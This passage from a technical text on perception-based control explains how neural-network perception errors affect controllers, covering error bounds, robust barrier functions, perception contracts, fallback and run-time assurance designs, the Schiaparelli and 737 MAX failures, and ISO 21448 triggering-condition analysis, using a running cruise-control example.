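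The slope can also be large where the errors are small. Suppose the network's error never exceeds 1 metre, but rises from −1 to +1 metre as the true gap goes from 39.5 to 40.5 metres. In that range s is 3, so the car can't settle at 40 metres and alternates between 0.67 metres too close and 0.67 metres too far. Bounding the error limits how far the car strays, but ensuring that it settles also requires a bound on the error's slope.

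Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* that perception errors, unlike textbook sensor noise, may be "wildly biased" and depend on the state. Several groups have designed controllers for such errors. These designs all need some limit on the error, and the value of their guarantees depends largely on where that limit comes from.

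### Staying near the training data

Dean, Matni and colleagues pair their virtual sensor with a bound that holds only near the states in the training data. They obtain it in two steps:

1. Train the network on images from known positions, and record its largest error there, R₀.
2. Collect more images densely around each training position, and find the largest slope S, the change in the error per metre of movement.

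At a distance D from the nearest training position, the error is then at most R₀ + S D. This is useful only if the car stays close to those positions, which depends in turn on the controller. Let D₀ be the distance from the training positions that the car would reach with perfect perception, and let Φ be the largest deviation that the loop can build up per metre of perception error. Then

D ≤ D₀ + Φ × error

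Combining the two inequalities gives

error ≤ (R₀ + S D₀) / (1 − S Φ)

provided that S Φ is below 1 and the car stays within the radius r where the engineer measured the slope. (The printed theorem omits the factor S in front of D₀, but the steps of its proof lead to the formula above.)

In the cruise-control loop, Φ is 1, because a lasting error of 1 metre eventually shifts the car by 1 metre. Suppose R₀ = 0.5 metres, D₀ = 2 metres and r = 5 metres. With S = 0.2, the error stays within about 1.1 metres and the car stays within about 3.1 metres of the training positions. With S = 0.8, the bound on the error is 10.5 metres. An error that large could take the car far outside the radius, so there is no guarantee.

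The loop in the table tolerated an error slope of up to 1.5, but the condition S Φ < 1 is stricter because it also covers errors that reduce the network's output. With a slope of −1, the network outputs the same gap wherever the car is, so the controller never corrects anything. Dean, Matni and colleagues prove that for a certain class of systems the condition can't be relaxed, because at the limit some error function makes the loop lose stability.

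The experiments tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with about 30,000 training images from around one fixed route. Standard controllers, including LQG, drove the car away from the training positions, where perception got worse and the control loop failed. Controllers designed with the extra condition kept the car within a limited distance of those positions.

The bound has the advantage of coming from measurements, but it needs two assumptions. The engineer has to assume a limit on how fast the error can change between the sampled positions. The basic analysis also treats the error as deterministic, so a slope measured in clear weather doesn't apply in fog.

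### A bound for every position

Dean and Recht show that a low average error, the usual measure in machine learning, isn't enough for control. Their example is a system that drifts away from its target unless the controller keeps correcting it. The sensor is perfect throughout its tested range except at one exact position, where it outputs zero, so its average error over that range is zero. But a reference path can steer the system onto that position. The wrong reading then causes a wrong command, which moves the system outside the tested range, and it never recovers.

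Dean and Recht therefore derive a bound that holds everywhere in a region at once. Their method drives the system to positions spread evenly over the region and records an image at each, with a label from a simple but noisy sensor. To interpret a new image, it averages the labels of similar training images. With T training images and p measured quantities, and apart from a slowly growing factor, the bound shrinks in proportion to

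T^(−1/(p + 4))

Halving the bound takes 2^(p + 4) times as many images, where p is the number of quantities being estimated. That is 32 times as many for a single distance and 1,024 times as many for the six numbers of an aircraft's pose. Reducing the bound tenfold takes 100,000 times as many images for the distance and ten billion times as many for the pose.

Dean and Recht point out that many robotics problems have few dimensions, so the method can be practical for them. It becomes much less practical if fog, glare and the type of vehicle ahead also change the image, because the engineer would presumably have to sample those evenly too. The bound also depends on how quickly the state can change between similar images, which they acknowledge is hard to measure.

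Both methods bound the network's error. An engineer can instead accept that this error may grow, and design the rest of the loop to be less sensitive to it.

### Trading accuracy for robustness

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, consider a fixed-gain filter whose assumed measurement variance may be wrong. They define its sensitivity as the increase in error variance per unit increase in measurement variance. In the running example, the sensitivity at gain K is K/(2 − K), which is 0.67 at the optimal gain of 0.8 and 0.33 at a gain of 0.5. The table gives the standard deviation of the error for both gains.

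| Actual variance of the camera | Gain 0.8 (optimal for R = 1) | Gain 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 m | 1.18 m |
| 5.76 | 1.99 m | 1.73 m |
| 25 | 4.10 m | 3.07 m |

The slower filter performs worse when R is correct but better once the actual variance exceeds 2.8. Al Makdah and colleagues prove that this trade-off is strict for linear filters. Among the filters that achieve the lowest sensitivity for a given accuracy, the Kalman filter is the most accurate and the most sensitive.

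They then simulated a vehicle following a path. The controller with the Kalman filter followed the path better near the nominal noise level, but the controller with the robust filter followed it better when the measurement variance was 25 times its nominal value. The trade-off also appeared with non-Gaussian errors from a camera in simulated clear and rainy weather.

The paper's title overstates the theorem. The theorem compares different filters for the same sensor, so it doesn't show that a more accurate network is less robust. A network with smaller errors in both clear weather and rain would improve every row of the table.

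Robustness here also has a narrow meaning. For a system that is stable by itself, the most robust filter under this definition has a gain of zero, so it ignores the camera. The theorem doesn't cover scale errors. In the cruise-control loop, a filter gain of 0.5 raises the limit on s from 3.25 to 5.5, but Doyle's example is a reason not to expect this in other systems.

To choose a filter on the trade-off curve, the engineer has to supply a limit on how much the variance might increase. Al Makdah and colleagues calculate the best filter for any such limit, but the limit has to come from elsewhere, such as tests in rain.

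### Tightening a safety constraint

A control barrier function deals with safety directly. The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For the car, h could be the gap minus 10 metres. The controller may let h fall, but only slowly when h is small:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge, h can no longer fall, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Software called a safety filter checks each command from the ordinary controller and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the inequality.

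The inequality needs the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace it with a stricter one that uses the estimate x̂ and a bound ε on the estimate's error. Write the rate of change of h as a(x) + b(x) u. The command u then has to satisfy

a(x̂) + b(x̂) u − ε (L_a + L_α + L_b |u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

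L_a, L_α and L_b are the largest rates at which a, α(h) and b can change with the state. Multiplying them by ε gives the most that an error in x̂ could distort the original inequality.

Suppose the car can set its own speed u directly, the vehicle ahead drives at speed v, and α(h) is 0.5 h. Then a = v and b = −1. Neither depends on the gap, so L_a and L_b are zero, L_α is 0.5, and the inequality becomes

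u ≤ v + 0.5 (estimated gap − ε − 10)

The controller subtracts the error bound ε from the estimated gap. At an estimated 33 metres with ε = 3, the car may approach at up to 10 metres per second instead of 11.5. If the true gap is 33 metres but the estimate is 45, the error is four times the bound, and the inequality allows 16 metres per second although only 11.5 is safe.

The term with |u| matters when the effect of a command depends on the state. A hard correction then has a less certain effect than a gentle one. If ε is large, there may be no command that satisfies the inequality, so the software often includes a slack variable, which allows violations but penalizes them heavily. This keeps the controller running, but the strict guarantee no longer applies.

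Dean, Taylor and colleagues simulated a Segway that estimated its position and tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 labelled images. With an ordinary barrier function, the Segway left the safe set. With the robust version, which assumed an estimation error of at most ε = 0.2, it stayed inside. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the bound, so the theorem didn't guarantee safety. The Segway stayed safe anyway because a worst-case margin usually has some slack.

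They assume this bound rather than derive it from the network. They note that machine learning favours low average error, while safety requires a bound at every point. They use a simplified model in which the error falls as the number of nearby training images rises. The model is still useful for planning data collection, because it shows where the safety constraint leaves little room for error and the engineer should collect more images.

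Sun and colleagues estimate the bound from data instead. They fit Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the average error and its spread for each network output, and design the controller for the resulting set of likely true states. If no safe controller exists for some outputs, the method lists them so the engineer knows which to improve. The set contains the true state with high probability only if the statistical model is right and the data resemble the conditions in use.

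### A margin for unfamiliar inputs

A fixed ε is too small when the car meets something new. Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, make the margin depend on an uncertainty score that should rise for unfamiliar inputs:

ε = φ × uncertainty score

φ is set to the largest ratio of error to score on familiar data. This resembles conformal prediction, with the maximum in place of a percentile, but it has no statistical guarantee for unfamiliar inputs.

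The test used a simulated model racing car with a lidar. The network had trained on round obstacles with a radius of at most half a metre, but the test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. One version of the method took its score from the disagreement within an ensemble of five networks, and the other used SCOD, which computes a score from a single trained network. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

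| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided | Steps in which the margin covered the distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier function | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| Adaptive margin, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| Adaptive margin, ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

In a second test, a simulated four-legged robot approached a cube in a washed-out scene resembling fog. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs with the ordinary filter and in none with either adaptive version.

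These improvements are large, but they don't confirm the theory. The barrier theorem requires the margin to cover the error at every step. The SCOD margin failed to cover the distance error in about four steps out of five (last column of the table), and the car still avoided every obstacle. The larger margins probably made the car turn away earlier, which was enough for a single stationary obstacle. No collisions in 1,000 runs is consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.3 percent in similar tests.

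The ensemble was the better of the two at distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but the car got stuck in two thirds of the runs that used it. The ensemble's scores for unfamiliar obstacles were often more than ten times those for familiar ones, so the margin left the car little room to move.

Before computing φ, Yun and Azizan discard calibration points whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average, about 15 percent of the data for the racing car with SCOD. They do this because a few points with very low scores and substantial errors would make φ too large. When they kept those points, φ for distance more than doubled and the car reached the goal in only 28 percent of runs. But a safety margin should protect against cases where the network makes a large error and the score is low, because the score then gives no warning of the error.

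### Perception contracts

The methods so far mostly start from the network's error and adjust the controller. A perception contract starts from what the loop can tolerate. It is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set of permitted network outputs. As Miao and colleagues define it, a contract has to meet two conditions over a set R of safe states and a chosen range of environments:

- **Conformance:** for every state in R and every environment in the range, the network's output lies in M(x).
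- **Correctness:** for every state in R and every output in M(x), the controller's command keeps the next state in R.

If both hold, a system that starts in R stays there.

Take the cruise-control loop with a gain of 0.8 and no filter, and let R contain all deviations of up to 10 metres. If the network's error is e, the next deviation is 0.2 x − 0.8 e, ignoring the motion of the vehicle ahead. Keeping this within 10 metres gives the largest permitted errors:

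| True deviation | Permitted error |
|---|---|
| 10 m too close | from −15 to +10 m |
| 0 | from −12.5 to +12.5 m |
| 10 m too far | from −10 to +15 m |

When the car is already too close, the contract allows larger underestimates of the gap than overestimates. A variance can't express that difference. The contract also allows a scale error, as long as the resulting outputs stay inside the set.

An engineer can prove correctness by analysing the controller and the car's dynamics. Conformance depends on the network and the weather. According to Miao and colleagues, earlier work checked it only on collected data. Separating the two properties replaces the vague question of whether perception is good enough with a specific property to test.

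Checking a contract requires the true state, which isn't available while the car is driving. Miao and colleagues therefore use the contract in reverse. For each network output, a second network produces a set of states that could have caused it. Software then picks the riskiest state in the set, such as the one closest to the vehicle ahead, and the controller acts as if it were the true state. This resembles certainty equivalence with a pessimistic estimate in place of the best one. They prove that the car stays safe if the set always contains the true state and any command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state.

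The second network was trained on 5,000 examples from three hours of simulated driving in 20 kinds of weather. The test combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. All 54 were safe with perfect perception. With the actual networks, only the nine in clear weather were safe, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. The corrected runs took on average only 2.8 percent longer than runs with perfect perception.

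In the other 12, the logs showed that the true state had been outside the learned set, so the theorem didn't apply. On test data, the set contained the true state only 91.2 percent of the time. Miao and colleagues expect any method that learns the set from data to have this problem. The test was somewhat easier than driving with an ordinary camera, because a simulated depth camera measured the distance once the network had found the vehicle.

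The 12 failures were spread unevenly across the three steering controllers, although all of them used the same networks on the same roads in the same weather.

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Still unsafe with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 15 | 9 |
| Stanley | 15 | 3 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 0 |

One likely reason is that each controller takes the car through different positions and angles, and the training examples covered some of these better than others. The learned set may therefore be reliable with one controller but not another, so an engineer who changes the steering software would have to test conformance again, even if the camera and network stay the same.

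## What the system does when an estimate is rejected

A controller can't apply a safety margin without an estimate, and sometimes it has no fresh one because a gate or monitor rejected the latest reading. Rejecting a bad reading helps only if the system still has a safe action and enough time to take it. Engineers have six main options, which they often combine.

| Option | What it needs | Main weakness |
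|---|---|---|
| Coast on the prediction | A good model of the motion | Uncertainty grows with every missed reading |
| Switch to another source | A sensor that hasn't failed for the same reason | The other source may be less accurate |
| Reduce speed or authority | Time for a gentler response to work | It can block a strong response that was necessary |
| Use a simpler, verified controller | Inputs that this controller can trust | It handles fewer situations |
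| Hand over to a person | Several seconds of warning | People react slowly to a problem they don't understand |
| Stop | A safe place to stop | A car stopped on a motorway is a hazard, and an aircraft can't stop in flight |

### Coasting on the prediction

When a Kalman filter rejects a reading, it coasts by default, meaning that its estimate follows the motion model alone. *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters* (Cantone and Chirkis, 2019), a US Navy report, describes how the filter ignores an unreasonable reading and skips the update, but still carries the state and covariance forward in time.

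In the running example, a good reading leaves a variance of 0.8 square metres, and each second adds 3.2. Suppose the controller can tolerate an error of 5 metres at two standard deviations.

| Readings missed in a row | Variance at the last missed reading | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 m |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 m |
| 2 | 7.2 | 5.4 m |

The car can therefore tolerate one missed reading but not two. If the variance grows evenly between images, it passes the limit about 1.7 seconds after the last good reading. Recovery is quick once the camera works again. Even after two missed readings, the next good reading gets a gain of 0.91 and brings the variance back down to 0.91.

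The 3.2 square metres describe ordinary changes in the gap. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres in those 1.7 seconds. Cantone and Chirkis warn that reasonableness tests can also reject good readings during hard manoeuvres. The filter may then discard the readings that show the vehicle braking, and coast on a prediction that assumes it is not braking.

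An engineer also can't rely on the computed variance alone to end coasting. If Q is far too small, the variance hardly grows and the filter can coast almost indefinitely. A separate limit on the number of missed readings prevents this.

### Backup states and overrides

A long run of rejections may mean that the error is in the filter rather than the sensor. In the handbook edited by Carpenter and D'Souza, Gramling writes that nobody can guarantee that an extended Kalman filter will stay converged, so designers should prepare for recovery. NASA's 2020 bulletin *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* includes three provisions for recovery.

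One option is a command that overrides automatic rejection, the "force" setting described earlier. Another is to reset the covariance without changing the state. Gramling considers a complete restart fairly drastic, because it discards an estimate that may still be good. For example, the filter with Q set to zero started rejecting good readings when its estimate was about 3 metres off. If an operator resets its variance to 25 square metres at that point, the next reading passes the gate and gets a gain of 0.96, which brings the estimate to within about 0.1 metres of the reading. The engineer still has to correct Q, or the filter will start rejecting good readings again. If the sensor really were broken, a reset would make matters worse, because the filter would accept the bad readings.

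The third provision is a backup state that receives no measurement updates after it is initialised, so a bad measurement can't corrupt it. Software can compare the filter with the backup to detect faults, restart the filter from the backup, or navigate by the backup while the filter is off. The backup needn't be very accurate. One type of backup orbit is accurate only to within tens of kilometres, which was enough for the missions that used it. On long flights, engineers usually have to refresh the backup from the filter at intervals, so they should check the filter before each refresh.

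Gramling also recommends saving the full state and covariance periodically. After a computer reset, the filter can carry the saved values forward to the present and continue, without a long wait to converge again.

A backup state works well in space because orbits are predictable. In the running example, a backup distance would have a standard deviation of 14 metres after a minute without measurements, so a car needs another source of measurements much sooner than a spacecraft does.

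### Schiaparelli

Forcing a measurement into the estimate can cause an accident if the system misidentifies which part is faulty. On October 19, 2016, the European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander was descending towards Mars when its parachute opened and the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure. According to the inquiry report, ESA's *ExoMars 2016* (2017), the sensor raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. As a result, the estimated attitude was off by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

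The radar then switched on and measured its distance to the ground correctly. To convert this distance into an altitude, the software used the beam's estimated angle from the vertical:

altitude = distance × cos(angle)

The cosine is negative for angles above 90 degrees. If the beam points straight down but the estimated angle is 165 degrees, a distance of 4 kilometres becomes an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.

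The software checked the radar against its own motion estimate, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any such disagreement would come from the radar, but they also knew that the lander couldn't land without it. The software therefore used the radar anyway after the time limit and combined it with its incorrect attitude estimate. Three seconds later it released the parachute, because the estimated altitude was below the release limit. It then fired the thrusters for 3 seconds instead of the 30 given in ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander fell from 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

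A check on the sign of the altitude would have caught the error. The inquiry board recommended this check and several others that need no extra sensor, such as checking that altitude doesn't change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second and that the lander doesn't accelerate downwards faster than gravity allows. The radar echoes were also evidence against the attitude estimate, since a radar pointing at the sky wouldn't receive echoes from the ground.

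The lander would still have needed something safe to do after a failed check. The board recommended backup modes for this, and believed that Schiaparelli might have landed by using the radar to work out which way was down. The lander also had some time, because the parachute was scheduled to stay attached for roughly another 45 seconds. A lander can't reattach a parachute, so its software should require stronger evidence for releasing one than for an action it can reverse.

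### The 737 MAX

The safeguards missing from the Boeing 737 MAX included a limit on authority, meaning how far an automatic function may move a control. Two of these aircraft crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the FAA (2022) explains the role of a software function called MCAS. At high angles of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail. MCAS was meant to give the control column the heavier feel that regulations require in those conditions.

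A wrong reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS. When the pilots countered it with the electric trim switches and then released them, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again. Each command moved the stabiliser further, regardless of its current position. If each command moved the stabiliser two units and the pilots undid only one, the stabiliser would be five units out of place after five cycles. Eventually the pilots could no longer compensate with the elevator, the control surface that their column moves.

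The FAA required changes to each part of this sequence:

| Problem | Required change |
|---|---|
| One bad sensor could activate MCAS | MCAS can't use a reading that differs from the other sensor's by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could repeat its command | It may activate once per high-angle event |
| Movements could add up without limit | MCAS stops while the pilots still have enough elevator control |
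| Safety depended on the pilots' speed | After any foreseeable stabiliser failure, safe flight must not depend on how quickly they carry out a procedure |

The sensor comparison deals with the fault that occurred in these crashes. The authority limit also helps if both sensors are wrong together, or if an error arises somewhere nobody considered.

The new software turns MCAS off when the two sensors disagree, because it can't determine which one is wrong. That is a good fallback here because the aircraft doesn't need MCAS to fly, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out. A car that gets its only distance measurement from a camera doesn't have that option.

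Limits on authority can also cause harm when the measurement is right. In Tempe, Uber's rules for automatic braking prevented hard braking that would at least have reduced the speed of the impact. An engineer has to compare the harm from a false command with the harm from blocking a correct one. This comparison was easy for MCAS because the aircraft could fly without it, but a car sometimes has to brake as hard as it can.

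### Handover time

Boeing's design followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Indonesian investigators it quotes concluded that the assumptions about how the crew would respond were wrong. The crew didn't understand what the aircraft was doing, and Boeing hadn't told pilots about MCAS.

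Engineers should treat handover time as a design quantity, like braking distance. The system has to stay safe by itself for at least as long as a person needs to notice the warning, understand the situation and act. In Tempe, the system could sound its alert only when the one-second pause ended, about 0.2 seconds before impact, so no operator could have prevented the collision by responding to the alert.

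In the running example, two standard deviations after T seconds without a reading are

2 √(0.8 + 3.2 T)

This gives 6.4 metres after three seconds and 11.5 metres after ten. Both exceed the 5-metre limit, so the system can't coast through even a three-second response.

Slowing down gives the driver more time. Suppose the vehicle ahead keeps a roughly steady speed and the car starts slowing by 1 metre per second squared as soon as it calls the driver. After ten seconds the gap has grown by 50 metres, far more than the uncertainty. But it grows by only half a metre in the first second, so the car needs some spare distance at the start. Slowing doesn't solve the problem if the vehicle ahead brakes hard or a driver behind is following too closely.

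### Run-time assurance

Engineers can build the fallback into the design from the start. Run-time assurance combines an untrusted component, such as a neural network, with a monitor, a switch and a trusted backup controller. When the network's output fails the monitor's checks, the switch passes control to the backup, which may operate with some restrictions. ASTM published a version for drones in 2017 as standard F3269.

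This design lets engineers concentrate verification on the monitor, the switch and the backup. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that this matters in aviation because developers have to show that their software meets its requirements and contains no unintended functions, but nobody can trace the contents of a neural network back to requirements.

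Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace demonstrated the approach on a network that guides a taxiing aircraft. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway centreline. Three monitors estimate the same distance without a neural network:

- **GPS:** integrates the velocity signal from a satellite receiver, and is the preferred monitor.
- **Computer vision:** finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it when GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and also uses it to correct the GPS position.
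- **Inertial:** integrates acceleration from the last good estimate when neither of the others is available.

The system predicts where the aircraft would stop and commands it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing works because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it points 5 degrees away from the centreline, it drifts 2.2 metres sideways over that distance. At half the speed, it drifts only 0.5 metres. Slowing also gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

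To produce failures, the team trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Because the team selected the failures, the demonstration confirms that the mechanism works but doesn't show how often it would miss a failure.

Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They probably can for taxiing. A monitor only has to recognise that the aircraft is getting too far from the centreline, which takes less accuracy than steering along it, and the backup only has to stop the aircraft. During a landing, the backup would have to keep flying it.

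### When the backup uses the same camera

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) also applies run-time assurance to a centreline tracker, but its switch can select either of two networks before resorting to the trusted backup. In simulation, the network that was more accurate overall failed when dirt covered certain parts of the camera lens, while the other was less sensitive to dirt. The switch therefore changes to the second network when the monitor detects dirt in one of those places.

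This is a sensible use of two imperfect networks, but both need the same camera, so a fully blocked lens would disable both. The second network is also no more trusted than the first, except in conditions where it worked in the simulations. The Collins design is better protected against losing the camera because its GPS and inertial monitors don't use images.

Failures of learned perception can last much longer than the faults coasting was meant to cover. A cosmic ray may spoil a single image, but glare lasts until the road turns and fog can last all morning. He and Schumann found that a network trained on images from nine in the morning worked well until about two in the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway and the tracker effectively stopped working. They therefore allowed it to operate only between 9:00 and 14:30. Avoiding the condition is better here than detecting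 it, because an aircraft that stopped at three o'clock would have to wait on the runway until the light changed or someone moved it.

The right response also depends on the cause. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues discuss an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. Its safety guarantees may fail because murky water degrades the sonar images or because a strong current changes how the vehicle responds to commands. Moving closer to the pipeline might help in murky water but would be dangerous in a strong current. Ruchkin and colleagues propose monitoring each assumption separately, which would help identify the cause, but they leave the choice of response to future work.

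False alarms limit how strict a monitor can be. At one reading per second, a gate with a 1 percent false-alarm rate rejects 36 good readings an hour. The car in the running example can coast through single rejections, so it needs a fallback only after two in a row. If rejections were independent, two in a row would occur about every 2.8 hours, ignoring the slight widening of the gate after each rejection. But a network's errors tend to repeat from one image to the next. If half of all rejections are followed by another, the car uses its fallback about every seven minutes.

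Drivers would probably switch off a system that slowed the car for no reason that often. Engineers can make the monitor more tolerant, as He and Schumann do by ignoring short, infrequent violations of their rules. But waiting to see whether a violation persists uses up time that the fallback may need, as Uber's one-second pause did in Tempe.

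## Finding the conditions under which perception fails

He and Schumann could keep their taxiing aircraft out of the afternoon shadows because they had found the problem in simulation. Engineers can restrict a function or build a fallback for it only when they know which conditions make it fail. For road vehicles, ISO 21448 sets out a procedure for finding those conditions before and after release.

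### The steps of ISO 21448

The clauses of the standard follow the order of the work. The right-hand column applies each step to the camera-based cruise control.

| Step | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Specify the function and where it may operate | Follow the vehicle ahead at a safe gap, on motorways, by day |
| Identify hazards and set a criterion for acceptable risk | The car fails to brake for a vehicle, or brakes hard for nothing |
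| Find functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions | The network misses vehicles in washed-out images, and low sun produces such images |
| Judge the system's response | Does the car still brake in time? |
| Modify or restrict the function | Add a radar, or switch the function off in low sun |
| Test known scenarios | Follow a test vehicle towards a low sun |
| Look for unknown scenarios | Drive for a long time on varied roads |
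| Decide on release | Compare the remaining risk with the criterion |
| Monitor in the field | Record and investigate every missed vehicle |

A modified function has a new specification, so the engineer goes back to the first step. For example, a radar that helps in glare may also make the car brake for a metal sign. ISO added the last step, field monitoring, in the 2022 edition. ISO doesn't intend the standard for existing functions, such as airbags and stability control, that have well-trusted test methods.

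The criterion in the second step can rest on several principles listed in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026). One is that the new function must be at least as safe as the system or driver it replaces, another is that its benefits must outweigh any new risks, and a third is that the developer must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A function can meet some of these principles but not others. For example, a cruise control that halves crashes overall but causes a few new ones in low sun could meet the first two and fail the third if a cheap radar would have prevented the new crashes.

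### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, numbered here as in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025). The examples are for the cruise control.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the vehicle ahead slows gently on a clear day | Area 2: the car drives into low sun |
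| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unusual trailer that the network happens to recognise | Area 3: a polished tanker that mirrors the road, before anyone has tested one |

The aim is to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. Discovering a hazardous scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, and a modification that works moves it on to area 1. Engineers can test area 2 directly because they have a list of its scenarios. They can't do this for area 3, but they can estimate how often new hazardous scenarios would turn up.

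Suppose a test fleet drives for 1,000 hours and meets 60 kinds of hazardous condition, 12 of them only once. The Good-Turing estimate, a standard statistical method for unseen categories, uses the kinds that occurred once as a guide to equally rare kinds that the fleet didn't meet. It predicts that new kinds will appear at a rate of 12/1,000 per hour, or about one every 83 hours, which is far too often for a release. The estimate assumes that somebody noticed every hazardous event during the test, and that the roads and the software stay the same afterwards.

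### Low sun in four steps

Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, describe a perception failure as a chain: a source in the surroundings affects one stage of perception, and the error then passes from stage to stage. With made-up but plausible numbers, low sun produces this chain:

1. **Low sun.** The car drives west at 25 metres per second shortly before sunset. A truck 60 metres ahead is doing 15 metres per second.
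2. **Washed-out image.** Sunlight scatters inside the lens and brightens every pixel. Suppose the back of the truck has a brightness of 40 units and the road 100. If the camera maps 0 to 100 units onto its 255 output levels, the two differ by 153 levels. If stray light adds 400 units everywhere, the camera has to fit 500 units onto the same scale, and the difference shrinks to 31 levels.
3. **Missed vehicle.** The network trained mostly on images with more contrast. It doesn't pick out the truck and reports an empty lane.
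4. **No braking.** With nothing to follow, the cruise control holds 25 metres per second. The gap closes by 10 metres every second, and the car hits the truck after six.

The camera, the network and the brakes have all worked as designed. Braking at 5 metres per second squared uses up 10 metres of the gap before the car matches the truck's speed, so the car has to start braking within five seconds of losing track of the truck. If the driver needs three seconds to respond, the car has to detect the problem and sound the alarm within two.

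An engineer can break the chain at any step. ISO groups the measures for doing so into changing the system, restricting its use, handing control to the driver, and protecting against foreseeable misuse.

| Step | Possible measure | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | Switch off when the sun is low and nearly straight ahead | Drivers lose the function on many commutes, and reflections off wet roads can dazzle the camera too |
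| Washed-out image | A lens hood, or a sensor with a wider brightness range | Stronger glare can still overwhelm it |
| Missed vehicle | More training images with glare, or a radar | Retraining may worsen other conditions, and a radar has its own false detections |
| No braking | Detect the poor image, slow down and call the driver | The detector has two seconds |

The first measure's restriction still works when the camera fails, because the car can calculate the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading.

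### A variance for each condition

Milder glare may leave the truck visible but make its distance less accurate. The engineer can then keep using the camera and change the measurement variance R. Suppose the standard deviation of the distance error rises from 1 metre to 4 metres in glare, so that R should be 16. In the running example, the filter settles as follows:

| In glare | R stays at 1 | R rises to 16 |
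|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| Standard deviation computed by the filter | 0.89 m | 2.39 m |
| Actual standard deviation | 3.29 m | 2.39 m |

The estimate improves somewhat, and the stated uncertainty becomes correct, so the controller can keep a longer gap. Unlike a variance the network outputs, each value of R comes from labelled images taken in one named condition, and an engineer can check it separately. Patel and colleagues describe a similar system by Cao and colleagues for locating a car in fog, which recognises the visibility range and adapts an extended Kalman filter.

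The scheme also widens the 99 percent gate, from 5.8 to 12.9 metres when R = 16. A reading of 45 metres when the filter predicts 33 would now pass and move the estimate by 4.3 metres. The engineer has accepted that such readings are ordinary in glare, so the gate can no longer reject them as outliers.

A larger R also doesn't help when the network misses a truck completely, because there is no reading to weight. It doesn't correct a bias either. The scheme works only if the car detects the condition, so whenever it misclassifies glare as clear air, the first column applies.

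### Expert lists

The oldest way to find triggering conditions is to have experts work through a list of prompts. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, the prompts are guidewords such as "no", "more" and "late". The team applies them to the measured distance, which could be missing, too long or late, and then asks what on the road could cause each failure.

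Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, worked in the other direction, from conditions to effects. They studied the emergency brake of a test robot with four lidars. Their starting scenario was a dry one-way road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. They built a database of conditions from the taxonomy in ISO 21448 and a British standard, then added one condition at a time to the scenario and discussed with developers and other experts how it would affect sensing, the detection software, decision-making and the brakes.

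Heavy snow could shorten the lidars' range so much that the robot would detect an object too late. Heavy fog could cause unnecessary braking, since the lidars might register fog particles as an object. The analysis suggested additional sensors for both hazards.

Heavy rain affected the brakes. The robot starts braking when the object is closer than

d = v ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v + a ρ)² / (2 b)

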